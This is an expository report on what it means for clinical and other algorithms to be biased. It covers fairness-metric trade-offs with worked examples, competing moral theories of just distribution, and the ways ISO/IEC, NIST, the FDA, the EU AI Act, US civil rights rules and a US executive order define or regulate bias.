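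| 2009 kidney equation | biased, mostly for Black patients | biased, if it delays their care without good reason | biased relative to measured GFR and to a rule against using race |
| 2021 kidney equation | biased for both groups, in opposite directions | disputed, because each direction has its own harms | biased relative to measured GFR, unbiased relative to a rule against using race |
| Bank loan | unbiased | disputed | unbiased relative to repayment, biased relative to equal approval rates |

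Data can settle a disagreement if people already agree on what should be measured. Everyone wants an oximeter to measure the level of oxygen in the blood, so the remaining questions are how large the error is, which devices have it and how many patients it harms. Researchers can answer all of these with larger studies.

Data can also show that two people had different targets without realising it. Sicker patients generally do cost more, so before Obermeyer and colleagues linked scores to medical records, a hospital could believe that cost and need were much the same. The records showed that the relationship between cost and need differed by race. They could not show that the programme ought to serve need, but few people who saw the figures would have defended cost as a measure of need, and the manufacturer began to change the label.

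Sometimes a better measurement makes a moral disagreement less important without resolving it. Doctors may never agree on whether it is worse to overestimate or underestimate a Black patient's kidney function, but the disagreement matters less if measuring cystatin C makes both errors small.

The bank loan is different. More data might show that the facts are not as described. Banks do not normally learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, so an algorithm trained only on past borrowers could be wrong about members of B without anyone knowing. Lending to a random sample of rejected applicants would test this. But even if the predictions turned out to be correct, and historians traced every difference in income to its cause, two people could accept all of it and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. One thinks an accurate forecast is a good enough reason to refuse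 a loan, and the other thinks it is not when injustice has made the forecast true.

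## Whether every difference between groups is bias

In the bank-loan case, both sides could see that the approval rates differed. Often people cannot agree on whether a model treats two groups differently, because it can treat them alike by one measure and differently by another.

### Equal error rates and unequal results

Suppose a hospital uses a model to test 1,000 patients from each of two groups for a disease. The disease affects 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. In both groups, the model correctly flags 90 per cent of patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of those who do not (its specificity).

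| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group flagged | 26% | 18% |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 50% |

In both groups, the model misses a tenth of the ill patients and wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy ones. But illness is less common in group B, so the model flags a smaller share of that group, and its flags there are more often wrong.

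The hospital cannot remove one of these differences without creating another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects them. Write p for the share of a group with the condition, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right, FPR for the share of healthy people whom the model flags, and FNR for the share of ill people whom it misses. Then

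FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting. The ill people whom the model flags make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each right one, gives the share of the group that is healthy but flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group that is healthy, gives the proportion of healthy people who are flagged.

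Suppose the hospital wants flags in group B to be right 69 per cent of the time, as in group A, without missing more ill patients. The false-positive rate in group B must then be 1/9 × 80/180 × 0.9, or 4.4 per cent. A healthy patient in group A would be more than twice as likely as one in group B to get a false alarm.

Equal selection is no easier to achieve. Even a perfect model would flag 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. To flag 26 per cent of group B, the same share as in group A, the hospital would have to add 80 patients the model had cleared. If it chose them at random, about one of the 80 would be ill.

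### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both sides' figures could be correct because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones in Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants. When those rates differ, at any cut-off where the label is equally reliable for both groups, the groups must differ in the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, or both.

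Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three criteria. The first is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people in each group who get a score of 30 per cent have the condition being predicted. The second is that people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people without it do too. A score can meet all three criteria only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups.

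The hospital's figures show why. Let x be the average score of ill patients and y the average score of healthy ones, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to the share who are ill, so

0.20 = 0.20x + 0.80y

0.10 = 0.10x + 0.90y

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.10 = 0.10(x − y), so x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every ill patient must have a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. Their theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

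Dropping one of the conditions doesn't help much. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) considers three broader requirements: that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and that a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in both groups. When the outcome is more common in one group, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of these requirements.

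A lottery can give groups equal selection rates and equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an invented example in which a bank gets mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. The bank selects 30 per cent of the good payers and 30 per cent of the bad payers in each group. Selection rates and error rates are therefore equal across the groups, but the bank could have done as well by choosing applicants at random.

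The theorem that gives Smola and Smola's paper its title is broader. If two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some further test, even when the condition is equally common in both groups. But their proof counts any detectable difference as a failure, including a difference in average height between men and women. Such a difference isn't unfair in itself, so the theorem doesn't show which of the remaining differences matter.

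One way to choose among fairness measures is to ask how people will use the predictions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter more for a decision to detain someone, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to everyone needs calibrated scores. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit tool for clinical models, calculates the competing measures and leaves the hospital to decide which failures are unacceptable.

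### Fairness metrics in medicine

In 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published Matos and colleagues' review as *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. It covers 63 metrics from 42 studies, up from 62 metrics and 41 studies in the earlier version. Only 19 of the metrics were designed for healthcare. Another review, *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found that none of 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 had evaluated a fairness metric.

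Of the 63 metrics, 48 compare how well a model performs in each group, which requires knowing the right answers. The other 15 compare only its outputs. Matos and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds depends on whether one accepts the recorded outcomes as a reference. A biopsy is a reliable guide to whether a man has prostate cancer, so it makes sense to check a model's predictions against biopsy results. But if the records reflect unequal access to care, a model that reproduces them equally well for each group will preserve that inequality.

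They suggest that comparing outputs might have revealed the problem with the care-management algorithm earlier. The comparison would have needed to be between equally ill Black and white patients, because overall selection rates seemed to favour Black patients. Matos and colleagues recommend conditional statistical parity, a metric that makes this kind of comparison, when a legitimate factor such as illness explains part of a difference.

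The only metric for clinical utility was subgroup net benefit, which Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. It counts the ill patients a model finds and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how bad a false alarm is. If doctors act on any risk above 10 per cent, they accept nine false alarms for each case found, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a case. Per 1,000 patients, the hospital's model then has a net benefit of 180 − 80/9 ≈ 171 in group A and 90 − 90/9 = 80 in group B. The figure is higher in group A simply because more people there are ill. Matos and colleagues treat this as an expected difference, and calling it bias would be odd, since the only way to close the gap without improving the model in group B is to make it less useful in group A.

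A gap in predictions may also have little effect on patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether a feverish child needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with the child's history of such infections and the duration of the fever. This made sensitivity significantly more equal between Black and other children. Of 112 Black children, 27 would get a catheter only under the new version and 7 only under the old one. Of 180 other children, 8 would get one only under the new version and 35 only under the old one.

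Anderson and colleagues then estimated each group's outcomes on a scale derived from the costs of care. The average hardly changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, a change they report as not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the gap stayed the same, because it more than halved and the sample was small. A scale based on costs may also miss much of how a catheter affects a small child. But the study shows that equal sensitivity and equal outcomes are separate goals that need to be measured separately.

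### Retinopathy screening

Choosing a measure does not settle when a difference between groups is wrong. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) say in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that unwanted bias does not always lead to unfair outcomes, which can also have other causes.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses an example loosely based on a real algorithm to explore the moral question. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can become severe enough to need a specialist. Trained human graders detect 90 per cent of severe cases among people who come for screening. An algorithm detects 97 per cent in an ethnic group, M, and 100 per cent in everyone else. In a variant, it detects only 89 per cent in M.

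| Missed cases per 1,000 | Group M | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithm, 97% and 100% | 30 | 0 |
| Algorithm, 89% and 100% | 110 | 0 |
| Graders for M, algorithm for the rest | 100 | 0 |

The first algorithm creates a gap where there was none, but it finds 70 more cases per 1,000 in the group that benefits less. Whether this is unjust depends on one's theory of just distribution.

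| Theory | Central idea | 97% and 100% | 89% and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarianism | inequality is always wrong overall | wrong to use | wrong to use |
| Moderate egalitarianism | inequality is always wrong in one respect, but benefits can outweigh it | acceptable to use, with a duty to reduce the gap | wrong in at least one respect |
| Prioritarianism | gains matter more the worse off people are | acceptable, because M gains, though M's results may need further work | wrong, because M loses |
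| Sufficientarianism | everyone should have enough | nothing wrong, if 97% is enough | wrong, because M gets less than standard care |
| Libertarianism | a distribution is unjust only if it results from force, theft or deception | nothing wrong | wrong, because patients expect standard care |

Muralidharan and colleagues add that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would also object to using the second algorithm on everyone, because keeping human graders for M would save 10 cases per 1,000 in that group without making other patients worse off.

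The libertarian's objection to the second algorithm is the weakest, because it relies on patients being deceived, and a clinic that told patients in M about the 89 per cent would not be deceiving them. Muralidharan and colleagues also make the better argument that doctors owe each patient at least the standard of care. Any plausible moral theory can recognise that duty, whatever the theory implies about distribution.

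But this duty doesn't depend on the difference between the groups. If the algorithm detected 89 per cent of cases in every group, patients in M would have the same complaint. The example shows that people with opposing theories can agree that care below a certain level is wrong, but not that they agree about inequality.

### Accusations of bias as moral demands

Muralidharan and colleagues use the two cases to argue for a narrow definition of bias. They say that calling an algorithm biased, in the normative sense, means claiming that someone has a moral duty to improve it, stop using it on everyone or compensate the people it fails.

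Muralidharan and colleagues then argue that a public moral demand is permissible only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. For example, it would be wrong to demand that everyone keep the Sabbath, because only some reasonable traditions require it. They consider such a demand authoritarian because the person making it is trying to impose their will on their moral equals. They apply this rule to laws, official guidelines, ethics committees, activism and social-media campaigns, but not to philosophy seminars or to a chief executive who decides that the company's own product is too biased to release.

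Muralidharan and colleagues count a disagreement as reasonable only if it is rational and would persist even if both people reasoned flawlessly, had equally good evidence and were adequately motivated by morality. Most everyday disagreements would fail this test. Muralidharan and colleagues think that some vaccine mandates meet the public-justification requirement, because anyone who rejects them has made a mistake or lacks some evidence.

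However, people can reasonably disagree about distributive justice and about responsibility for existing injustice, so the least demanding reasonable theory of each applies. In a more complicated version of the retinopathy case, members of M are at least 20 per cent of people with diabetes but only 7.3 per cent of those referred to specialists. Discrimination has pushed many of them into insecure work, and they cannot afford time off for screening. The 97 per cent algorithm would lower their share of referrals to 7.1 per cent. Of every 1,000 referrals under the old system, 73 are for members of M. The algorithm would add about 6 referrals for members of M and 103 for other patients.

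Panch and colleagues would call the algorithm biased because it widens an unjust gap. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that one can reasonably doubt whether a diagnostic tool, or even a hospital, is responsible for fixing the labour market. Their definition therefore counts an algorithm as biased only if it is less accurate for a group, its use is unjust by even the most permissive reasonable theory, and its users undeniably caused the injustice by shirking their responsibilities. By this definition, the 97 per cent algorithm is unbiased in both versions of the case, and the 89 per cent algorithm is biased.

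### Objections to the definition

The definition relies heavily on existing practice. Suppose that graders had found 90 per cent of cases in other patients but only 70 per cent in M, and that a new algorithm finds 100 and 75 per cent. It improves care for everyone and still misses 250 of every 1,000 cases in M. The algorithm is unbiased if the minimum is what patients in M get now, but biased if the minimum is 90 per cent for all patients. Muralidharan and colleagues describe the standard of care as what a doctor's peers expect, which suggests one standard for all patients. But doctors base their expectations on what they are used to. If graders everywhere had found only 85 per cent of cases, the 89 per cent algorithm would have met the standard.

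The definition also depends on who counts as reasonable. A very permissive libertarian might see nothing wrong with a loan program that rejects Black applicants and accepts white ones with identical finances. If that view were reasonable, nobody could publicly call the program biased. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that defenders of this view would have to show either that such discrimination neither harms nor disrespects anyone, or that the harm and disrespect are not wrong. They add that these defenders have hardly tried to do so. Other libertarians think discrimination is wrong but that the law should not punish it. They can still call the program biased, because they prefer social pressure as the remedy.

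This answers the extreme case well, but much depends on what counts as "reasonable". Muralidharan and colleagues accept that if someone refuted libertarianism and classical liberalism, their definition would become more egalitarian. Which theories are stricter about inequality can also change with the setting. Many libertarians regard taxation for welfare as an unjust taking, so they might object to *any* inequality in how a government distributes the proceeds. In a tax-funded hospital, they could be stricter than sufficientarians. A hospital's auditor would have to settle a dispute in political philosophy before deciding whether a 3-point gap is bias.

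The most serious objection is that the argument treats inaction as neutral. Critics must justify their demands to every reasonable person, but the hospital may install the algorithm without doing so. Yet the hospital also has power over other people, since patients generally cannot choose who or what reads their scans. If the hospital had to meet the same requirement, and if strong egalitarianism is reasonable, some patients could reasonably object to the 97 per cent algorithm. Others could object to keeping the human graders, who miss 200 cases where the algorithm misses 30 (counting 1,000 in each group). Both choices would fail the requirement, so the hospital could not use it to decide between them.

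Muralidharan and colleagues could reply that installing a tool is not a demand, because it doesn't order anyone to do anything. This reply is more convincing for an app that customers can ignore than for a public screening service. Forst's right to justification, which Giovanola and Tiribelli applied to healthcare algorithms, puts the burden on the hospital, which owes reasons to the patients in M. Anyone who puts the burden on the critics instead must already believe that imposing a demand is worse than imposing a risk, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

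The argument does not entirely assume its conclusion, because it gives a reason for the asymmetry, which is that people should not push one another around. It is most persuasive when an accusation leads to a legal penalty or public shaming. It is less persuasive when a researcher reports a gap and asks the developers to reduce it, because that hardly pushes anyone around.

### The egalitarian reply and levelling down

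A moderate egalitarian can accept the 97 per cent algorithm and still call it biased. On this view, the hospital should use it because it prevents blindness in both groups, but the developers should keep improving it until it serves M equally well. Prioritarians may agree that the developers should continue. If the gap exists because the developers collected too few images from M and could easily get more, reaching 97 per cent is a poor reason to stop.

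Matos and colleagues add a practical reason to care about a gap even when everyone benefits. Models often get worse as patients and hospital practices change, and the groups that benefited least at first may be the first to suffer. This is called fairness drift. They cite a study of US veterans' hospitals in which a model for pneumonia after surgery lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients over ten years. In the retinopathy case, a loss of 8 percentage points would take M from 97 per cent to 89, below the human graders, while other patients would still be at 92.

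The classic argument against egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. A hospital could close the gap by making the algorithm miss 30 of every 1,000 cases in the other patients too. This would help nobody in M, but an egalitarian must say it is good in at least one respect, because it removes an inequality. A strong egalitarian would even have to prefer the human graders, who missed 100 cases in each group, to the algorithm.

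Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this happens in practice. Engineers usually define fairness as a small gap between groups, and software can close a gap by making the better-off group's results worse. They call this outlook "strict egalitarianism by default" because engineers adopt it without having argued for it. In medicine, it means missing more cancers in one group without helping another. They object only to losses that help nobody, and accept that a hospital with a limited number of scans may have to take some from one group to find more disease in another.

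The moderate egalitarian can answer that equality is only one value among several. Deliberately missing 30 cases is good in one respect but terrible in another, so no sensible hospital would do it. This answer is consistent, though many people find it hard to see anything good in missing those cases. The objection refutes the rule that a smaller gap is always better, but not the claim that the *existing* gap is unfair, because a hospital can also close it by improving the results for M.

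Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum sensitivity of 98 per cent, the developers would have to find 10 more cases per 1,000 in M and would have no reason to change the results for other groups. Matos and colleagues also favour a minimum acceptable performance for all groups over equality regardless of the consequences. A minimum avoids levelling down, but someone has to choose it, and the algorithm that fails at 98 per cent would pass at 90. Measuring the gap between groups as well would show whether the same group was always just above the minimum.

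### Groups, individuals or everyone

All these comparisons are between groups, and 61 of Matos and colleagues' 63 metrics also compare groups. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found 184 uses of metrics that compare performance between groups, but only 12 papers that examined fairness to individuals. Seven of those papers tested whether a model gave similar results to similar people, and five tested whether its prediction changed when the researchers altered an attribute such as the patient's recorded sex.

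Metrics for individual fairness are scarce partly because someone has to define which people count as similar. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) points out that group metrics need only the predictions, the outcomes and the group labels, whereas individual fairness also needs a measure of how alike two people are. Two patients with the same scan may differ in age, other illnesses and access to follow-up care, and doctors may disagree about which of these differences should count.

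Group averages can still hide people with serious grounds for complaint. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman, whose disadvantages may not show up in separate checks of age, race and sex. Finer groups would help in her case, if there were enough data, but they would not help patients who share a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the 30 cases per 1,000 that the algorithm misses in M are all people with cloudy lenses, whom it would miss at every screening. Their problem is quite different from that of people whose disease was missed by chance and will probably be found at the next scan, but the sensitivity is 97 per cent in both situations.

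Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition covers these patients if the disadvantage is unfair, because it includes individuals as well as groups. Koçak and colleagues' definition also covers them, because it requires only a systematic error that may harm some patients. Muralidharan and colleagues' definition would cover them only if people with cloudy lenses count as a group, and it has no criterion for what counts as one.

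An algorithm that missed 150 of every 1,000 cases both in M and in everyone else would pass any comparison between groups, as would the model that overestimated every patient's risk of a heart attack. Koçak and colleagues could call the algorithm biased if its errors consistently leaned towards missing disease. Muralidharan and colleagues could not, because it is equally accurate for everyone. They would have to object that it falls below the standard of care, the same objection that applied to the 89 per cent algorithm.

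## Definitions in technical standards and law

An algorithm that misses 15% of disease cases in every group of patients can count as biased under the FDA's draft definition for medical AI. The US civil rights rule on hospitals' decision tools does not cover this fault, because the algorithm treats every group alike. Officials have to choose how to word a definition, and their choice affects what developers and hospitals must look for.

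### ISO/IEC: a difference in treatment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint technical standards, chose the broadest definition. Their *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment can be any action, including observing, predicting or deciding. A program that sorts galaxies for astronomers is biased in this sense, even though it harms nobody.

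The ISO/IEC definition names a manifestation and the things or people affected, but no source. Its standard is equal treatment, which no classifier can meet, because treating everything alike would mean putting everything in the same class. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish desired bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias, which is not part of those objectives. They trace unwanted bias to people's habits of thought, to the data and to engineering decisions. For example, a CV-screening program that favours long unbroken service disadvantages people who took time off to care for someone.

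ISO/IEC use "unfair" only for a system's outcomes and their effect on society. They decline to define fairness because ideas of it vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. In one of their examples, a university that mostly hires people with the relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair. In another, a policy of rejecting every candidate is unbiased but will seem unfair to the qualified ones.

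The standards do not consistently distinguish bias from unfairness. Their definition of "treatment" includes predictions and decisions, which are outcomes, and one of their examples of harmful bias is a hiring system that favours one gender. They also define "statistical bias" separately, as a consistent offset from the true value. A model that overestimates every patient's risk by 5 points has statistical bias, but it has no bias in the general sense because it treats everyone alike.

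The document is a technical report, so it describes good practice and imposes no requirements. The 2021 edition is still current, and the Singapore Standards eShop lists a national version from 2026 under the country's Biomedical and Health Standards Committee. CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), the European edition of a newer ISO/IEC text, adds techniques for reducing unwanted bias. A hospital could write either document into a purchasing contract but has no duty to follow them.

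### NIST: systemic, statistical and human bias

In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) divide AI bias into three categories, mainly by source. They start from the statistical meaning, in which an AI system is biased when it shows "systematically inaccurate behavior", but consider this too narrow to convey all the risks.

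Systemic bias comes from institutions whose procedures favour some social groups over others. This can happen without any prejudice if most people follow existing rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from errors such as an unrepresentative sample. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, such as giving more weight to evidence that confirms one's beliefs. ISO/IEC name similar sources but put society's prejudices under human bias, whereas Schwartz and colleagues give institutions a separate category.

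The care-management algorithm shows why it is useful to treat systemic bias as a separate category. A statistical check against recorded costs would have found little wrong with the algorithm, because the problem was the health system's unequal spending. Schwartz and colleagues want developers to look for such problems before they start designing, when someone decides how to frame the task and whether it needs AI.

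In this account, bias can affect individuals, organisations and society at large. The standard for judging bias depends on its category. Statistical bias is a departure from the truth, while systemic bias is a departure from equal regard for social groups. The account also includes biases that are deliberate and beneficial, as when a shop's software learns what a customer likes.

The 2022 NIST guidance by Schwartz and colleagues is voluntary. It is still current, but it belongs to a series that supports NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which NIST is now revising. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That list does not include bias, but the guidance's main examples of systemic bias are institutional racism and sexism, so systemic bias seems the category most likely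 to change if NIST revises the guidance too.

### FDA: incorrect results

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guide for companies that want to sell AI medical devices in the United States, treats bias as error. It defines AI bias as "a potential tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way". The errors can affect a device's safety and effectiveness for "all or a subset" of the people it is meant for. A subset may be one sex or age group, or the patients seen in a certain type of clinic or examined with a certain machine.

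The FDA later repeats the definition and adds a source of the bias, either limits in the training data or mistaken assumptions in the machine learning. The definition then contains all three elements and closely resembles the one from Koçak and colleagues. The standard is the truth, or the best evidence of it that doctors can get. The word "tendency" also places the bias in the device itself, rather than in the flawed data or the wrong diagnosis, so a device can be biased before it has misdiagnosed anyone.

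One of FDA's examples concerns photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. If the photographs of diseased skin include a ruler and the others do not, a model may learn to recognise rulers instead of melanoma. If the test photographs have the same flaw, the model will still appear accurate. FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data. It also recommends that companies describe the patients and equipment behind the data, explain how the data represent the intended users, and keep test cases out of the training set. For this last precaution, FDA cites the predecessor of PROBAST+AI.

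The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups "similarly", a standard of equality that the definition does not contain. The retinopathy algorithm that detected 97 per cent of severe cases in group M might be accurate enough for every patient, but the company would still have a difference between groups to report.

The guide was still a draft in July 2026, and FDA's agenda for device guidance put the final version on its "B-list" of lower priorities. The guide gives hospitals no duties, and even the final version will only make recommendations to companies, which may take another approach that satisfies the law. Companies must still convince FDA's reviewers that their device is safe and effective, and the reviewers can ask for more information.

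### The EU AI Act: bias defined by its likely effects

The European Union's AI Act does not define bias, but Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are "likely to affect the health and safety of persons", harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, restates this list of effects.

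Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the source of bias is the data, and its manifestation is any of three likely effects: an effect on people's health and safety, a negative impact on fundamental rights, or discrimination prohibited by EU law. The affected parties are people in general or, for discrimination, protected groups. Because one effect is enough, Article 10 can cover an error that endangers every patient equally as well as one that disadvantages a minority, so lawmakers did not have to decide whether bias is an error or an injustice.

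The word "likely" means developers cannot wait for proof of harm. A developer who trained a high-risk system on data with no category for homemakers, as in the Spanish hearing study, would have to address the gap if it was likely to worsen diagnoses. Article 10 also highlights feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the policing example.

A hospital that uses a high-risk system has narrower duties. It must follow the developer's instructions and, if it controls the input data, make sure those data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

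None of these obligations applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The European Commission may also limit individual requirements for some products if their own safety laws give equivalent protection.

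According to the wording reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, EU law already allows developers, under strict safeguards, to "exceptionally" process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, and to other kinds of AI. People interviewed by Aquino and colleagues disagreed about whether to record such data at all.

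#### A European standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards. A developer who follows an approved standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers. *Standardised bias?*, a critique of this process, points out that the ISO/IEC documents on bias that Europe has adopted so far are not standards in the full sense.

The planned standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft. The German standards institute lists an English version from November 2026 under the title *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. According to the summary on StandICT.eu, its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. This is close to Danks and London's neutral definition, with the provider and deployer choosing the benchmark for judging bias.

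The objection about the bank that wants surnames to affect credit ratings applies here too, because the bank could write that rule into its specification. The summary adds the words "in the context of the AI Act", so a company presumably could not use its specification to excuse illegal discrimination. But where the law does not cover a difference, whether it counts as bias might depend on what the company wants.

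### Section 1557: discrimination by hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all American hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including AI and the formulas for kidney function.

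Under the rule, a hospital "must not discriminate" through its use of these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From May 2025, it also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it found. The duty falls on the hospital even if it bought the tool from someone else. The source is the use of a tool, the manifestation is discrimination, the affected parties are people with a protected characteristic, and the standard is civil rights law. The operative text does not use the word "bias".

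A hospital's duty to search for tools depends on the tools' inputs, which do not always reveal unequal results. The hospital would have to identify the 2009 kidney equation because race was an input, although the rule does not ban such inputs outright. It would have no specific duty to look for a tool like the care-management algorithm if that tool used only past bills, but the general ban could still apply.

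A developer could also take a tool off the hospital's list by deleting the protected characteristics. Mihan and colleagues' example of heart disease and stroke showed that this does not necessarily make the tool's results more equal.

### Ideological neutrality in US procurement

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, uses "unbiased" to mean politically neutral and factually accurate. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" require the language models that federal agencies buy to put truth first and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements that users cannot see and did not ask for. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts. The source of bias here is the developer's choices, and the manifestation is a slanted answer.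 The affected parties are the officials and citizens who rely on the answers, rather than patients or disadvantaged groups. One of the order's complaints is about an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. ISO/IEC, by contrast, give a hiring system that favours a historically underrepresented gender as an example of bias with a positive effect. A deliberate adjustment for under-representation can therefore be a fault under the order even if ISO/IEC would consider it a remedy.

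### Unfairness, discrimination and liability

| Text | Source | Manifestation | Affected parties | Standard | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | not in the definition | difference in treatment | objects, people or groups | equal treatment; for unwanted bias, the system's objectives | nobody |
| Schwartz and colleagues | institutions, data and computation, human thought | error or disadvantage | individuals, organisations, society | depends on the category | nobody |
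| FDA (draft) | training data or mistaken assumptions | systematically incorrect results | all or some intended patients | the best available truth | nobody, though reviewers may ask for evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | data | danger to health or safety, harm to rights, or discrimination | people in general, protected groups | safety, fundamental rights and discrimination law | developers, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
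| Section 1557 rule | use of a decision tool | discrimination | people with any of six characteristics | civil rights law | hospitals with federal funding |
| Executive Order 14319 | developers' choices | partisan or untruthful answers | users of government AI | neutrality and accuracy | federal agencies and, by contract, their suppliers |

None of these texts uses the word "unfair" in its operative definition or duty, though ISO/IEC use it often elsewhere without defining it. The reason is probably that unfairness is harder to check than error. An FDA reviewer can compare a device's results with biopsies to see whether they are incorrect, but would need a theory of justice to reject the device as unfair. When officials want to rule out injustice, they refer to existing law. The phrase "discrimination prohibited under Union law" leaves the moral question to legislators and courts, who have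 already answered part of it. This partly meets the objection that a moral definition of bias is incomplete until someone decides what is unfair.

The term "discrimination" tends to replace "bias" when the law forbids a result. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts recognise two kinds: disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact, which means that a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. In hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

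Courts have not agreed on a single test for judging a gap between groups. They may ask whether the gap could be due to chance, and federal appeals courts disagree on whether it must also be large enough to matter in practice. Comparing groups can miss unlawful treatment of an individual. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may be liable if an assessment screens out one applicant because of a disability, even if disabled applicants as a group do as well as other applicants.

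Lawmakers can also attach binding duties to the word "bias", as in Article 10. Once it applies, a developer who never examined the data will have broken the law, even if no one has suffered discrimination. But the developer must only look for bias and take appropriate measures, which is easier than eliminating it. Section 1557 makes the discrimination itself unlawful. The US procurement order comes closer to requiring an absence of bias, because a supplier can lose a contract if its model is not "unbiased".

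The term a rule uses affects which patients it protects. Suppose a diagnostic model misses more tumours in scans from one manufacturer's machines. This is bias under FDA's definition, and Article 10 would cover it if the cause was in the data and the missed tumours were likely to endanger patients. Section 1557 would cover it only if the patients scanned on those machines disproportionately shared a protected characteristic.

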